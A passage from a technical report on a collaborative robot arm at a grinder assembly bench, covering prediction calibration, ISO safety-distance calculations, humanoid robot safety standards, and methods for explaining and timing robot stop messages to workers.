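The formula maximises the average time saved, which may not be what the workers want. If 90% of guesses are right, the arm saves an average of 1.6 seconds per grinder, or about two minutes over a shift of 80, but it brings the wrong part eight times. The illustrative requirements for the bench allow only two early arrivals per shift. If the same limit applied to wrong parts, 97.5% of the guesses would have to be right, or the arm would have to guess less often.

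Some wrong guesses barely disrupt the work. If the side handle can go on before or after the guard, a worker who planned to fit the guard may take the handle from the arm and fit it first. This is efficient, but the arm is then choosing the order of the work. It also makes the predictions look more accurate than they are if the system counts every accepted part as a correct guess. To measure the real accuracy, engineers need a trial in which the system records its predictions while the worker fetches the parts.

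That trial can also show whether the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that guesses scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Neural networks often produce scores that are too high. If guesses scored 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, the arm will act on them and lose an average of 2 seconds each time, instead of saving the 1.6 seconds the formula predicts.

To check calibration, an engineer groups the recorded guesses by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its guesses that were right. If the scores are too high, a common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. The engineer chooses the number that makes the probabilities best fit the recorded results. This changes the scores but not which action ranks first.

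The recordings for this check should come from workers the model was not trained on, because scores calibrated on familiar workers would probably be much too high for new ones. The check also needs plenty of data. If 83% of guesses are really right, a sample of 100 could easily show 76% or 90%.

### Keeping the arm at a safe distance

Counting the cost of a wrong guess in seconds is acceptable only because a separate safety function prevents injuries. While the arm is moving freely, this function usually relies on presence detection to keep the arm at a minimum distance from the person, a method called speed and separation monitoring. The minimum distance is:

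S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B_s + C_i + Z

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Minimum distance between person and arm | To be calculated |
| v_h | Speed at which the person may approach | 1.6 m/s |
| T_r | Time the sensors and controller need to react | 0.1 s or 0.5 s |
| T_s | Time the arm needs to stop once it brakes | 0.3 s |
| v_r | Speed of the arm towards the person | 1 m/s |
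| B_s | Distance the arm travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C_i | How far a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensors detect it | 0.2 m together with Z |
| Z | Allowance for errors in the measured positions of person and arm | Included above |

The person may keep approaching until the arm has stopped, so v_h applies during both the reaction time and the stopping time. The arm continues at full speed during the reaction time and then travels the braking distance. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m. With 0.5 seconds, it is 1.28 + 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 2.13 m.

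Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 m to the required distance. In the grinder recordings, the quickest method for reporting completed steps was more than 8 seconds late, and an 8-second delay would require 21.6 m. Even a camera system that met the bench's one-second limit would need 3.4 m.

A slower arm can work closer to a person, but it still needs some distance. For an arm that moves at 0.25 m/s and stops within 0.1 seconds and 2 cm, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the minimum is 0.57 m, mostly because the person may still be moving. An arm that hands over a disc or holds the housing has to come closer than that, so the bench relies on force limits or a monitored standstill instead.

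The formula is a simplified version of the one in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for cobots published in 2016. IBF Solutions reports that ISO 10218-2:2025, the current international standard for robot applications and cells, has absorbed the specification's content. It lists speed and separation monitoring as one type of collaboration, alongside power and force limiting and hand-guided control. The summary on iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements* includes minimum separation distances and speed limits among the standard's topics. The method is therefore still current, but a revision can change individual terms or default values, so whoever builds the bench should take the formula and the walking speed from the 2025 text before calculating a real distance.

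The builder should start with Part 2 of ISO 10218. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for the integrators who combine a robot with other equipment.

The standard also covers how reliable each safety function must be. Engineers express this as a performance level from a to e. At level d, the probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour. The previous edition often required level d regardless of the robot or its use, according to *More safety for humans and machines*, an article by the sensor manufacturer SICK. The 2025 edition sets a level for each function, such as the emergency stop or speed monitoring, according to the risk. IBF Solutions adds that very weak robots now have their own class and usually need only level b.

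For comparison, the illustrative requirements for the camera system allow two early arrivals in a shift of about six hours. The two rates measure different things, because a performance level mainly concerns faults in the safety system, while a model can output a wrong label when nothing is broken. This difference is another reason to keep the safety system separate from the model. Engineers have established ways to estimate how often a scanner or relay will fail, but no comparable way to estimate how often a neural network will mislabel a worker who was not in its training data.

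### Should recognition shrink the safety distance?

The safety distance allows for the worker walking straight at the arm at any moment. A worker holding a screwdriver in one hand and the guard in the other is very unlikely to do that. If the system can recognise what the worker is doing, keeping the arm more than a metre away seems wasteful. A large distance means more stops, slower work and a bigger station, and people sometimes disable safeguards that stop a machine too often.

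Yusuf and colleagues describe the choice as one between three circles around the worker. The smallest covers the space the worker needs for the current task, the middle one covers the reach of fully stretched arms, and the largest allows for a fall. A robot that always stays outside the largest circle is the safest but has the least room to work. They propose that the robot choose a circle according to the situation, using a decision model that accounts for what the robot can't observe directly. They tested the approach in simulation.

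However, an action label only describes what the worker is doing now, while a safety distance has to cover what the worker might do before the arm stops. A worker correctly labelled as tightening a screw can still slip or lunge after a falling washer. At 1.6 m/s, a person covers 0.64 m in the 0.4 seconds that the arm in the first example takes to react and stop. Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest circle does not guarantee safety if the worker falls or stretches out an arm unexpectedly. Such accidents are also rare in training data, so a model is likely to be least reliable when they happen.

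Their model also accounts for the worker's emotions, including aggression, which they suggest measuring with a camera aimed at the face or a headset that records brain signals. In the European Union, an employer would have to show that this falls under the safety exception to the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. Even if it does, a worker might reasonably object to wearing the headset.

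A learned system might still be reliable enough. Conventional scanners also fail occasionally, and there would be little reason to reject a recognition system that made dangerous errors just as rarely. But the evidence would be very hard to collect. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous errors occur less than once in a million hours, a test would have to run for about 3 million hours without a dangerous error. That would take a thousand stations about four months of continuous operation, and a retrained model would need new evidence.

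For now, it is better to let recognition make the arm more cautious and never less. The controller can apply this rule by always using the lower of two speeds:

arm speed = min(speed the safety function allows, speed the recognition system suggests)

If the system predicts that the worker is about to reach across the bench, the arm slows early. It then reaches the minimum distance less often and makes fewer abrupt stops, which recovers some of the lost productivity. The arm still can't go faster or come closer than the safety function allows, even when the system labels the worker as busy. Workers may get used to the early slowing and reach in with less care, so the safety distance must still be large enough to protect them when the prediction fails.

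### Humanoid robots

An industrial arm bolted to the floor stays in place when it stops, but a two-legged humanoid robot needs power to keep its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it fall on somebody. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) identifies this as one of the main engineering problems with humanoids. It cites a projection that companies will ship more than 50,000 of them in 2026 and notes that international safety standards for them are still in development.

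The main standard is ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. Agility Robotics, the American company that proposed it, prefers the term "dynamically stable" because people disagree about what counts as a humanoid, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed the document as a committee draft under consultation. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The standard will cover only the robot. ISO plans a second part on integrating such robots into a workplace, and a humanoid at the grinder bench would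 need both.

There is also little research on standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, which lagged behind the technology.

China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A speed limit reduces the force of a collision but does less to reduce the separation distance, because the robot's own movement accounts for only 0.25 m of the 1.09 m in the example. The formula also has no term for a robot that falls over.

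Balancing robots are difficult to stop safely, as Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* shows. An early version of the company's humanoid, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller. Later versions carried the controller on board and could come to a controlled stop before the power went off. Agility still kept every robot it had deployed behind physical barriers.

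In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby using sensors and AI, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes this as apparent fear, but a simpler explanation is that kneeling leaves the robot less far to fall.

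Crouching takes time, though. If a robot needed 2 seconds to reach a safe position and the other values stayed as in the 1.09 m example, the minimum distance would be 3.8 m. A person coming round a corner may already be closer than that when the sensors first detect them.

The robot crouches when it detects a person, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it needs to recognise whether that person is tightening a screw or carrying a box. However, Digit 5 uses AI for the safety function itself, which goes further than the laser scanner at the grinder bench. Agility argues that this requires measured performance, ways to detect when the AI fails, and continued monitoring once the robot is in service. Detecting a person is a narrower task than recognising an action, so it should be easier to test thoroughly.

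There is little public evidence yet of how well Digit 5 does this. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots had worked more than 65,000 hours by the unveiling, but the earlier models did that work behind barriers. It also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable near people than similar wheeled robots and pose a bigger safety risk.

Agility aims for Digit 5 to share a space with people at a safe distance. The arm at the grinder bench has to hold a housing while somebody drives screws into it, so a humanoid in its place would need to work much closer to people than that.

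## Producing explanations of what the robot does

When the arm stops with the disc halfway to the bench, the scanner, the camera system and the task program may all have contributed. Software that explains the stop has to identify which one mattered. It can look up the reason in a log of safety limits, compare the robot's plan with an alternative, trace the control program, score the inputs of a learned model, or have a language model write an account of the logs. Each method suits a different question, so the statement it produces can be true without explaining the stop.

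### Testing whether a stated cause is the real one

The main test of any explanation is how faithful it is to what caused the behaviour. For language models, *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. Matton measures a concept's actual influence by editing it in the input and seeing how much the model's answer changes.

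Engineers can test a robot's explanation for a stop by replaying the recorded stop in simulation, changing only the stated cause, and checking whether the arm still stops. For example, if the explanation on the screen was a hand near the arm, they move the hand away in the replay. If the arm still stops, either the hand was not the cause or there was a second one.

A message can pass this test and still be wrong about the worker, because the robot may really have waited because of an outdated label. The test also requires engineers to rerun the software with one input changed, which is easy when the robot follows a list of rules but hard when one large neural network controls it.

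### Reading the reason from recorded constraints

The most direct method is to save the reason at the moment of the decision. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, describe how to do this for safety decisions. At each moment, the robot holds a safety state:

S = (H, R, E, P)

H describes the worker, including position and direction of movement. R describes the robot's pose, speed and load. E describes the surroundings, including conditions such as a blocked view. P contains the fixed safety limits, such as the minimum distance.

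The task program proposes an action, and the safety controller checks it against the limits. If the situation breaks a limit, the controller replaces the action with a safer one. If it breaks several, a fixed order of priority decides. The controller then saves a record:

D = (S, u, C)

Here u is the action the robot took and C is the set of constraints that were active. The software answers three kinds of question from this record:

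| Question | How the software finds the answer |
|---|---|
| "Why did you stop?" | It looks up the constraint in C that triggered the stop |
| "Why didn't you continue?" | It takes the other action and finds which limit that action would break |
| "What if I step back?" | It copies the state, moves the worker in the copy, and checks the same limits again |

The worker can't talk the robot into a looser limit, because P stays fixed in every calculation.

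In the paper's example, a robot carries a steel beam across a construction site and a forklift blocks its view. The robot's visibility confidence falls to 0.52, below the limit of 0.6, so it slows down and can give the low confidence as the reason. In a similar exchange, a worker offers to guide the robot past the forklift, and the robot replies that it can follow if the worker stays within one metre on its right.

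That last answer is doubtful because the paper elsewhere uses 1.5 m as the distance at which the robot must stop. A guide one metre away would therefore trigger a stop unless guided mode has its own limit, and the rules listed for the prototype don't include one. Xu and colleagues demonstrated the prototype on a scripted scenario without users. A trial with real limits would probably have exposed the conflict.

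An explanation that copies the cause from the controller's record is almost guaranteed to be faithful. It can still mislead if two limits were active and the screen shows only one, because the worker will fix that one and the arm will still not move. The screen should show every active limit, or at least show the second as soon as the first is fixed.

The bigger gap for the grinder bench is that the log covers only safety. The designer has kept action recognition out of the safety function, so "wait while the worker is tightening the guard" is an ordinary task rule. When the arm waits for that reason, C is empty and the log doesn't explain the wait. Recording task rules in the same format, with the action label and the rule that used it, would fix this.

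### Comparing the plan with the worker's alternative

A log of constraints can't explain why the arm is scheduled to bring the guard later instead of now, because no constraint prevents the arm from handing it over now. The planner, the program that chooses the order of the robot's actions, put other actions first.

People often ask why a plan contains one thing rather than another. For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90% were contrastive in this sense, and 157 were "why" questions. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan at all.

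In this method, software turns the worker's question into a constraint and adds it to the planning model. The same planner then solves the restricted problem, and a separate program checks the new plan against the original model. The worker sees both plans with the differences highlighted and can ask about either. The 2026 review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* still describes this way of turning questions into constraints.

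Suppose the arm is holding the housing while the worker drives screws into it, and the worker asks, "Why not hand me the guard now?" In the original plan, the arm holds the housing for 20 seconds, lets go in 2 and fetches the guard in 8, for a total of 30 seconds. To answer the question, the software makes a second plan in which the guard must come first. The arm lets go (2 seconds), fetches the guard (8), grips the housing again (4), holds it (20) and lets go (2), for a total of 36 seconds. The software then answers, "Handing you the guard now would take 6 seconds longer, because the arm would have to let go of the housing and grip it again."

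Putting the comparison into words is a separate problem, because two full lists of actions would be tedious to read. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, compare plans by cost, expected duration and number of tasks, then describe only the differences. Here the differences are 6 more seconds and two more actions.

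Comparing the robot's plan with one that follows the user's suggestion can mislead if the second plan is poor. In the main example by Krarup and colleagues, a warehouse robot prepares a shelf at minute 8, and the user asks why it doesn't do so at least 8 minutes later. The new plan prepares the shelf at minute 17 and finishes 7.5 minutes later than the original, because the first robot now blocks the second. But the question allowed a start at minute 16, and nothing in the plan seems to prevent one, so about a minute of the reported delay seems to come from the planner rather than the user's suggestion. Planners often return a workable plan that isn't the best one, and on hard problems they may find none in the time available. A worker could then be wrongly told that an idea is slow or impossible.

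The 6 seconds saved may also not be why the planner chose the original plan. It may have found that plan first and never evaluated the alternative. Krarup and colleagues accept that their method can't answer questions about the planning process. To test the stated reason, an engineer can add 10 seconds to the original plan, for example by making the guard slower to fetch at the end, and rerun the planner. Handing over the guard first is then 4 seconds faster. If the planner still puts the guard last, something other than the time saved decided the order.

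### Tracing a behaviour tree

Many robots follow a behaviour tree, a control program that engineers draw as a branching diagram. Several times a second, the program sends a signal from the top of the tree down through its branches. Each step returns success, failure or "running". A *sequence* runs its steps from left to right and fails as soon as one fails. A *fallback* tries its options from left to right until one works.

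At the grinder bench, a fallback could first try a sequence that checks whether the worker has finished the guard and whether the path is clear, then brings in the disc. If either check fails, the sequence fails and the fallback moves to its second option, which is to make the arm wait.

The simplest explanation identifies the check that failed, but this can be incomplete. Suppose the worker is still tightening the guard and a box is also in the arm's path. The first check fails, so the program never runs the second. The screen shows a message to finish the guard, but after the worker does so, the arm still doesn't move because the box is in its way.

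In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) solve this with a search. Their software builds a causal model from the tree and from engineers' knowledge of what each step reads and changes. To explain why the arm waited instead of bringing the disc, the software changes one earlier value at a time and recalculates the outcome. If no single change would make the arm bring the disc, it tries pairs. In the example with the box, it would find that both the label and the path have to change, so the message could be "Waiting: you are still tightening the guard, and something is blocking the arm." The search applies the faithfulness test to every possible cause, so it can only return reasons that pass the test in the model.

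To evaluate the method, Love and colleagues changed one starting value in a simulation, found the first difference in behaviour, and checked whether the software listed the changed value among the reasons. It did so in all 687 cases in which randomly generated trees behaved differently, and in all 196 such cases in a simulated memory exercise led by a robot whose tree had 33 steps. In the memory exercise, the search for reasons took half a second on average and 1.3 seconds at most. The grinder bench must show a reason on the screen within half a second of the stop, so common messages should not depend on a search.

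The perfect score shows that the search works when the causal model is right. The model was right in these tests because the researchers had written the simulation themselves. On a real bench, an engineer might forget to record that a step reads the pedal, and the search would then never find the pedal as a cause. The method also assumes that the same inputs always lead to the same result, but a real gripper sometimes drops a part.

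Another problem is the length of the answers. In the memory exercise, the search returned about 10 explanations per question, and once it returned 37. A designer would have to choose in advance which ones to show, for example only those the worker can act on.

The method should extend to state machines, which list a robot's possible states and the conditions for moving between them, though Love and colleagues leave that for future work. In both cases, the search can show that the arm waited because the camera system's label was "tightening", but not why the camera system assigned that label.

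### Explaining what the camera system recognised

A neural network has no list of rules that would explain why it output "finished with the guard". Engineers can instead use SHAP, the feature attribution method from the fatigue study, to score how much each input contributed to that output. An input's score is the average effect of adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs.

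Take a recogniser with two cues: the screwdriver is in its holder, and the hands are away from the guard. Suppose the probability of "finished" is 0.10 with neither cue, 0.60 with only the holder cue, 0.30 with only the hands cue, and 0.95 with both. The scores are:

holder = ½ × [(0.60 − 0.10) + (0.95 − 0.30)] = 0.575

hands = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.95 − 0.60)] = 0.275

The attribution scores add up to 0.85, the full rise in probability from 0.10 to 0.95, and make the holder cue appear twice as important as the other cue. But the arm comes in only when the probability is above 0.8, and removing either cue would bring it below that, so both are equally necessary for the arm to come in. An attribution score can therefore describe the model's output correctly and still be misleading about what the robot did.

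The standard tools have other weaknesses. *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?* (Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) points out that the computation needed for SHAP values grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs already give more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values. LIME, another common method, can give different explanations for nearly identical cases, which would confuse an operator or a maintenance manager.

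For video, attribution usually produces a heatmap. A bright patch over the worker's right hand doesn't show whether the screwdriver, the glove or the hand's position mattered. An engineer can test whether the screwdriver mattered by recording the step again without it and comparing the labels.

Researchers have also tried to explain predictions of human movement. In *Towards Explainable Human Motion Prediction in Collaborative Robotics*, Vanuzzo, Borsatti and colleagues (2024) identified the most important inputs to a prediction model and linked its joint rotations to action labels. Features related to the action made the predictions more accurate than a weak baseline, which assumes the person doesn't move. The labels could still make the output easier to read, since "reaching for the disc" is easier for a technician to understand than a list of joint angles.

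A more promising approach for the grinder bench is to build the recogniser from cues that people can understand. An example comes from *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026), in which Xiong, Feng and colleagues estimate mental workload during assembly with a cobot. Their system divides the workspace into areas for storage, assembly, instructions and robot handovers. For each area, it scores how directly the head and upper body face it and how close the hand is:

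head or body score = 1 − angle / 180°

hand score = 1 − distance / diagonal of the workspace

It then adds the scores with weights that depend on each cue's reliability. In a simplified example with two cues, the head has a weight of 0.6 and the hand 0.4, and the workspace has a diagonal of 1.5 m. The worker glances towards the arm but keeps a hand on the guard. The head is 45° away from the assembly area and 18° away from the handover area, and the hand is 0.6 m from the handover area.

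assembly = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.85

handover = 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.78

The system assigns the worker to the assembly area because the hand is still on the guard. If the hand moves to a point 0.3 m from both areas, the scores become 0.77 and 0.86 and the assignment changes. Anyone can check this explanation with a calculator.

A ranking of the cues can't always explain the output, because the system changes its output only when more than half of the recent camera frames support the new area. Just after the worker lets go of the guard, the cues already point to the handover area, but the output still shows assembly. A faithful explanation at that moment would be that too few recent frames support the handover area.

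Xiong and colleagues' system doesn't detect finished steps, so a version for the grinder would need its own tests. The evidence for its workload score is thin. Ten people with an average age of about 22 assembled a gearbox, and the score was significantly associated with heart signals in seven of the nine who had complete data. Xiong and colleagues don't report whether the score rose or fell with those signals, and one of their p-values is negative, which is impossible. They call the result a behavioural proxy, not a direct measure of workload.

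The system keeps five separate indicators alongside the overall score, so a rise in workload can be traced to, for example, searching for a part or hesitating during a handover. It records hesitation when the worker's hand barely moves during an unfinished task with the robot. At the grinder bench, this rule would also count a worker carefully steadying the housing as hesitating.

### Having a language model write the sentence

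A language model can turn a page of logs into a readable sentence and answer follow-up questions in the worker's own words, but this fluency also makes its mistakes hard to notice. For example, the worker is tightening the guard in most recordings of an approaching arm, so "I stopped because you are still tightening the guard" will sound plausible at almost any stop. The model can give this explanation even when the robot actually stopped because a hand was near the arm.

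Love and colleagues compared their search with two language models, Phi-4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models received the behaviour tree, the complete log and a description of the task. In 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, they named the value that the researchers had changed. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because one of the prompts allowed only a single reason while the search could list dozens. A fairer measure is the share of the models' stated reasons that could have changed the outcome, but the best result on it was only 59%. With the simpler prompt, 188 of Phi-4's 190 explanations cited variables that didn't exist.

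Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model would very likely do much better. The designer would still have to work out which of its sentences are wrong.

One solution is to separate finding the cause from putting it into words. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos and Ahsan (2026) use an ontology, a formal description of concepts and their relations, to supply the facts about what happened. The language model only turns these facts into natural sentences and adapts the sentences to the user's feedback, though it can still add details that aren't in the facts. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), which divides the work similarly to explain an agent's behaviour, also warns that language models are prone to inventing information.

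*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) distinguishes two checks on a generated explanation. One compares the text with the structured report that the language model received, and the other compares it with the original record of what the system did. The second check is needed because the report may be incomplete. If the software that prepared the report left out the scanner reading, a sentence about tightening could pass the first check and fail the second.

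A stop at the grinder bench has perhaps ten possible causes, so the bench's designer doesn't need a language model for the main message. A fixed sentence for each cause, with a blank for the part's name, is faster and can't contain made-up details. A language model would be more useful to the maintenance technician, who may want to ask why the arm stopped more often on Tuesday and has time to check the answer against the log.

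### Robots controlled by one large learned model

All the methods so far rely on parts that engineers can name, such as a limit, a plan, a check or a label. A vision-language-action model lacks most of those parts. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands directly. If such a model pauses with the disc in the gripper, it may have no rule for waiting until the guard is tight. The cause is spread over billions of numbers learned from recordings.

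One approach is to train the model to write out its reasoning before the robot moves. This can improve the robot's performance even if the text isn't the real reason for the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) separates functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose it. The paper's strict definition of faithful reasoning requires the action to follow from the text. For example, if someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in a driving model's reasoning, the car has to turn right.

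That is difficult to test at scale, so they looked for contradictions instead. They added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes and tested four models. Both the text and the planned path responded properly to the hazard in only 4.5% to 7.6% of cases. In one scene, a model's text stated that the car would yield, but the car steered without braking. Another model's text included a plan to slow down, but the planned speed went up.

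The low scores partly reflect the artificial images, which none of the models had seen in training. Foutter and colleagues report that training for consistency made their model 1.6 times as good as a leading one, but with 66 scenes that is roughly five successes against three. Their larger test, on about 20,000 ordinary driving scenes, is stronger evidence. Compared with training only to predict the path accurately, training for consistency raised the share of fully consistent explanations from 43% to 61%, but it also increased the error in the predicted path by about 4%. Even a fully consistent explanation doesn't prove faithfulness, because the model could choose the action in some other way and write an explanation that matches it.

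In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment by changing a robot model's written reasoning. They gave the model instructions that named the wrong object in ten simulated tabletop tasks, then replaced its reasoning with what it would have written for the correct instruction. The success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points but stayed 38 points below normal. The text therefore influences the robot's movement but isn't its only cause. An explanation taken from that text would be only partly faithful, and a worker couldn't tell which parts were faithful. In these tasks, only the language revealed the goal, so the text may matter less where the scene makes the goal obvious.

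Other researchers have cut the reasoning short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) forces the model to act after each step of its reasoning and measures how much each action differs from the final one. If the action hardly changes after the second step, the remaining steps probably didn't affect the movement. *Do What You Say* (2025) addresses a related gap between the written plan and what the robot's movements physically bring about.

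A model can also show its plan as a picture. *MolmoAct* (2025) presents a robot model that outputs its planned path through the scene before outputting motor commands. At the grinder bench, a projector could draw that path on the table. The worker would see where the arm is heading, but not why it is going there or why it has stopped.

The last approach is to look inside the network. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls this field significantly underexplored and reviews the early results. Researchers have found internal signals that, when strengthened, make a robot move faster or higher. They have also used probes, small models that read information from the network's internal values, to recover spatial relations between objects. A probe shows only that the information is present, and *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that establishing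 that it matters requires an intervention. Controlling a robot's speed is also far from explaining, in terms of the guard, why the robot is waiting.

If a factory used such a model at the grinder bench, the scanner and safety controller would have to stay separate from it, and every stop they cause could still be explained. The designer could also let the model choose only from named actions, such as "fetch the disc" or "wait", so that the log would show which action it chose, though not why.

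### One stop, three explanations

The arm is carrying the disc towards a waiting point near the bench. The worker has two guard screws left to tighten and leans out to catch a third that is rolling away. The scanner detects someone 0.95 m from the arm, which is closer than the 1.09 m minimum, so the arm stops. The camera system's label is still "tightening the guard", but the control program checks the label only when the arm reaches the waiting point.

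| Method | Sentence | Result of changing the stated cause in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint log | "Stopped: someone is too close. Move back and the arm will continue." | With the person at 1.3 m, the arm moves |
| Comparison of plans | "Bringing the disc now would save no time: the guard still needs two screws." | With the guard finished, the arm still stops |
| Feature attribution | "Label: tightening the guard. Main cue: screwdriver in the right hand." | With a different label, the arm still stops |

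All three sentences are true, but only the first explains the stop. The second explains the order of the work, and the third explains a label that the program hadn't yet used. A language model given all three facts could give any of them as the explanation. The sentence about the guard may sound the most natural to someone who has been working on the guard all morning.

When the worker leans back, the arm continues to the waiting point and stops again. This time nobody is too close, so a log of safety limits alone would contain no reason for the stop. The arm is waiting because of the label given to the worker's action, and a log that also includes task rules would produce the message "Waiting: you are still tightening the guard."

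If the worker has finished but is still holding the screwdriver, the designer can turn the attribution into a useful instruction: "Waiting: you are still holding the screwdriver. Put it in its holder when you have finished." The designer should first check in a replay that putting the screwdriver away changes the label. Otherwise, the worker may put it away and the arm still won't move.

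## Choosing when and how to tell the worker

A worker who is wearing ear protection and looking at a screw can miss the message "Waiting: you are still holding the screwdriver", even if it gives the true reason for a stop. The designer also has to decide when a message appears, how long it is, and how it reaches someone whose eyes and hands are busy.

### Before, during or after the action

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for self-explaining systems, defines timing by comparing t_E, when the explanation comes, with t_X, when the event happens. An explanation comes before the event if t_E < t_X, during it if t_E = t_X, and after it if t_E > t_X.

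At the grinder bench, when to explain depends on what the worker can still do. Before the arm comes in with the disc, the worker can move a hand out of the way. During a stop, the worker can step back or press the "finished" button. After the stop, the worker has moved on, and the explanation is mostly useful to a technician looking for a pattern in a week of stops.

A spoken warning has to start early because it takes time to say. Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025), in *Timing the Message*, model such warnings for tasks like driving and piloting. They assume about 0.3 seconds per word, and they assume that people begin to react once they have heard what to do. That gives a minimum lead time:

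lead time = 0.3 × words up to the end of the instruction + reaction time + time to act

Suppose the worker needs 1 second to react and 1 second to move a hand, and the arm takes 3 seconds to come in. "Hands clear, the disc is coming" must start 2.6 seconds before the arm arrives, so there is just enough time. "I am bringing the disc because you have finished the guard, so keep your hands clear" must start 6.8 seconds ahead, so the arm would arrive before the worker heard the instruction. The instruction should therefore come before the reason. In simulations with simulated rather than real people, a system that allowed for these delays raised success rates by over 40% compared with methods that ignored them.

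Earlier explanations are often better when there is no emergency. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) cites a study in which they led to better understanding. A system can also give a long explanation in parts during the job, but the parts have to suit the task. In a simulated rover mission, *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) found that people did worse with an explanation split at random than with the same explanation given whole.

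### Offered or on request

People mostly want an explanation when something surprises them. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) had 33 people from universities read scenarios in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3.

*Adaptive Explainability for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* (2025), from the Austrian research centre Pro²Future, describes a study with similar findings in a setting closer to a factory. A cobot in a simplified industrial task sometimes paused, delivered the wrong part or moved ambiguously. The researchers asked participants to think aloud, interviewed them, and recorded their pupil size and heart rate. Participants wanted to know the cobot's status and what to do, and they preferred short texts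 and light signals. Pro²Future reports that demand for guidance was especially high during unexpected events. The study was qualitative, and the centre reports neither the number of participants nor the physiological results, so it is a good source of ideas for the bench but can't justify a threshold.

Wang and colleagues use a simple rule to judge when a robot's action would surprise the user. For each robot action, the software keeps a set of actions that the user expects next. If the robot is about to do something outside that set, the software explains the action and then adds it to the set. If the sets start empty, the software explains an action the first time it follows any given action.

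This rule would fail at the grinder bench when the arm repeats an action for a different reason. The arm might first wait with the disc because the worker is still tightening the guard, and the screen would explain why. If a box blocked the arm at the same point an hour later, the software would give no explanation because it already lists "wait" as an expected action. The designer should therefore store each action together with its cause. The rule also assumes that workers learn from one explanation, which is unlikely on their first day. Wang and colleagues suggest separate sets for each user, but these would be personal data. A "new to this bench" setting that the worker can switch on may be a better choice.

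Further detail can wait until the worker asks for it. *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* (Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues, 2024) studied the messages that human teammates exchanged in a simulated emergency. Most of the explanation-related messages were requests to clarify a decision or an action. A single "why?" control that explains the arm's latest action would probably answer most questions. It should be a pedal or a large button, because gloves make touchscreens awkward and noise makes voice commands unreliable.

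Explanations on request don't help a worker who has no reason to ask. Someone who has fitted a guard backwards usually believes it is on correctly, so the system has to point out the mistake without being asked.

### Short or detailed

Participants in the kitchen survey also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave only the action scored about 1.5, and those that gave only the overall goal scored about 1.6. Those that gave the key circumstances behind the action, such as the robot being unable to open the dishwasher with its hands full, scored 4.4. Adding a redundant action lowered the score to 4.1, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.9. The participants could take their time reading, so people under time pressure would probably mind the extra text more.

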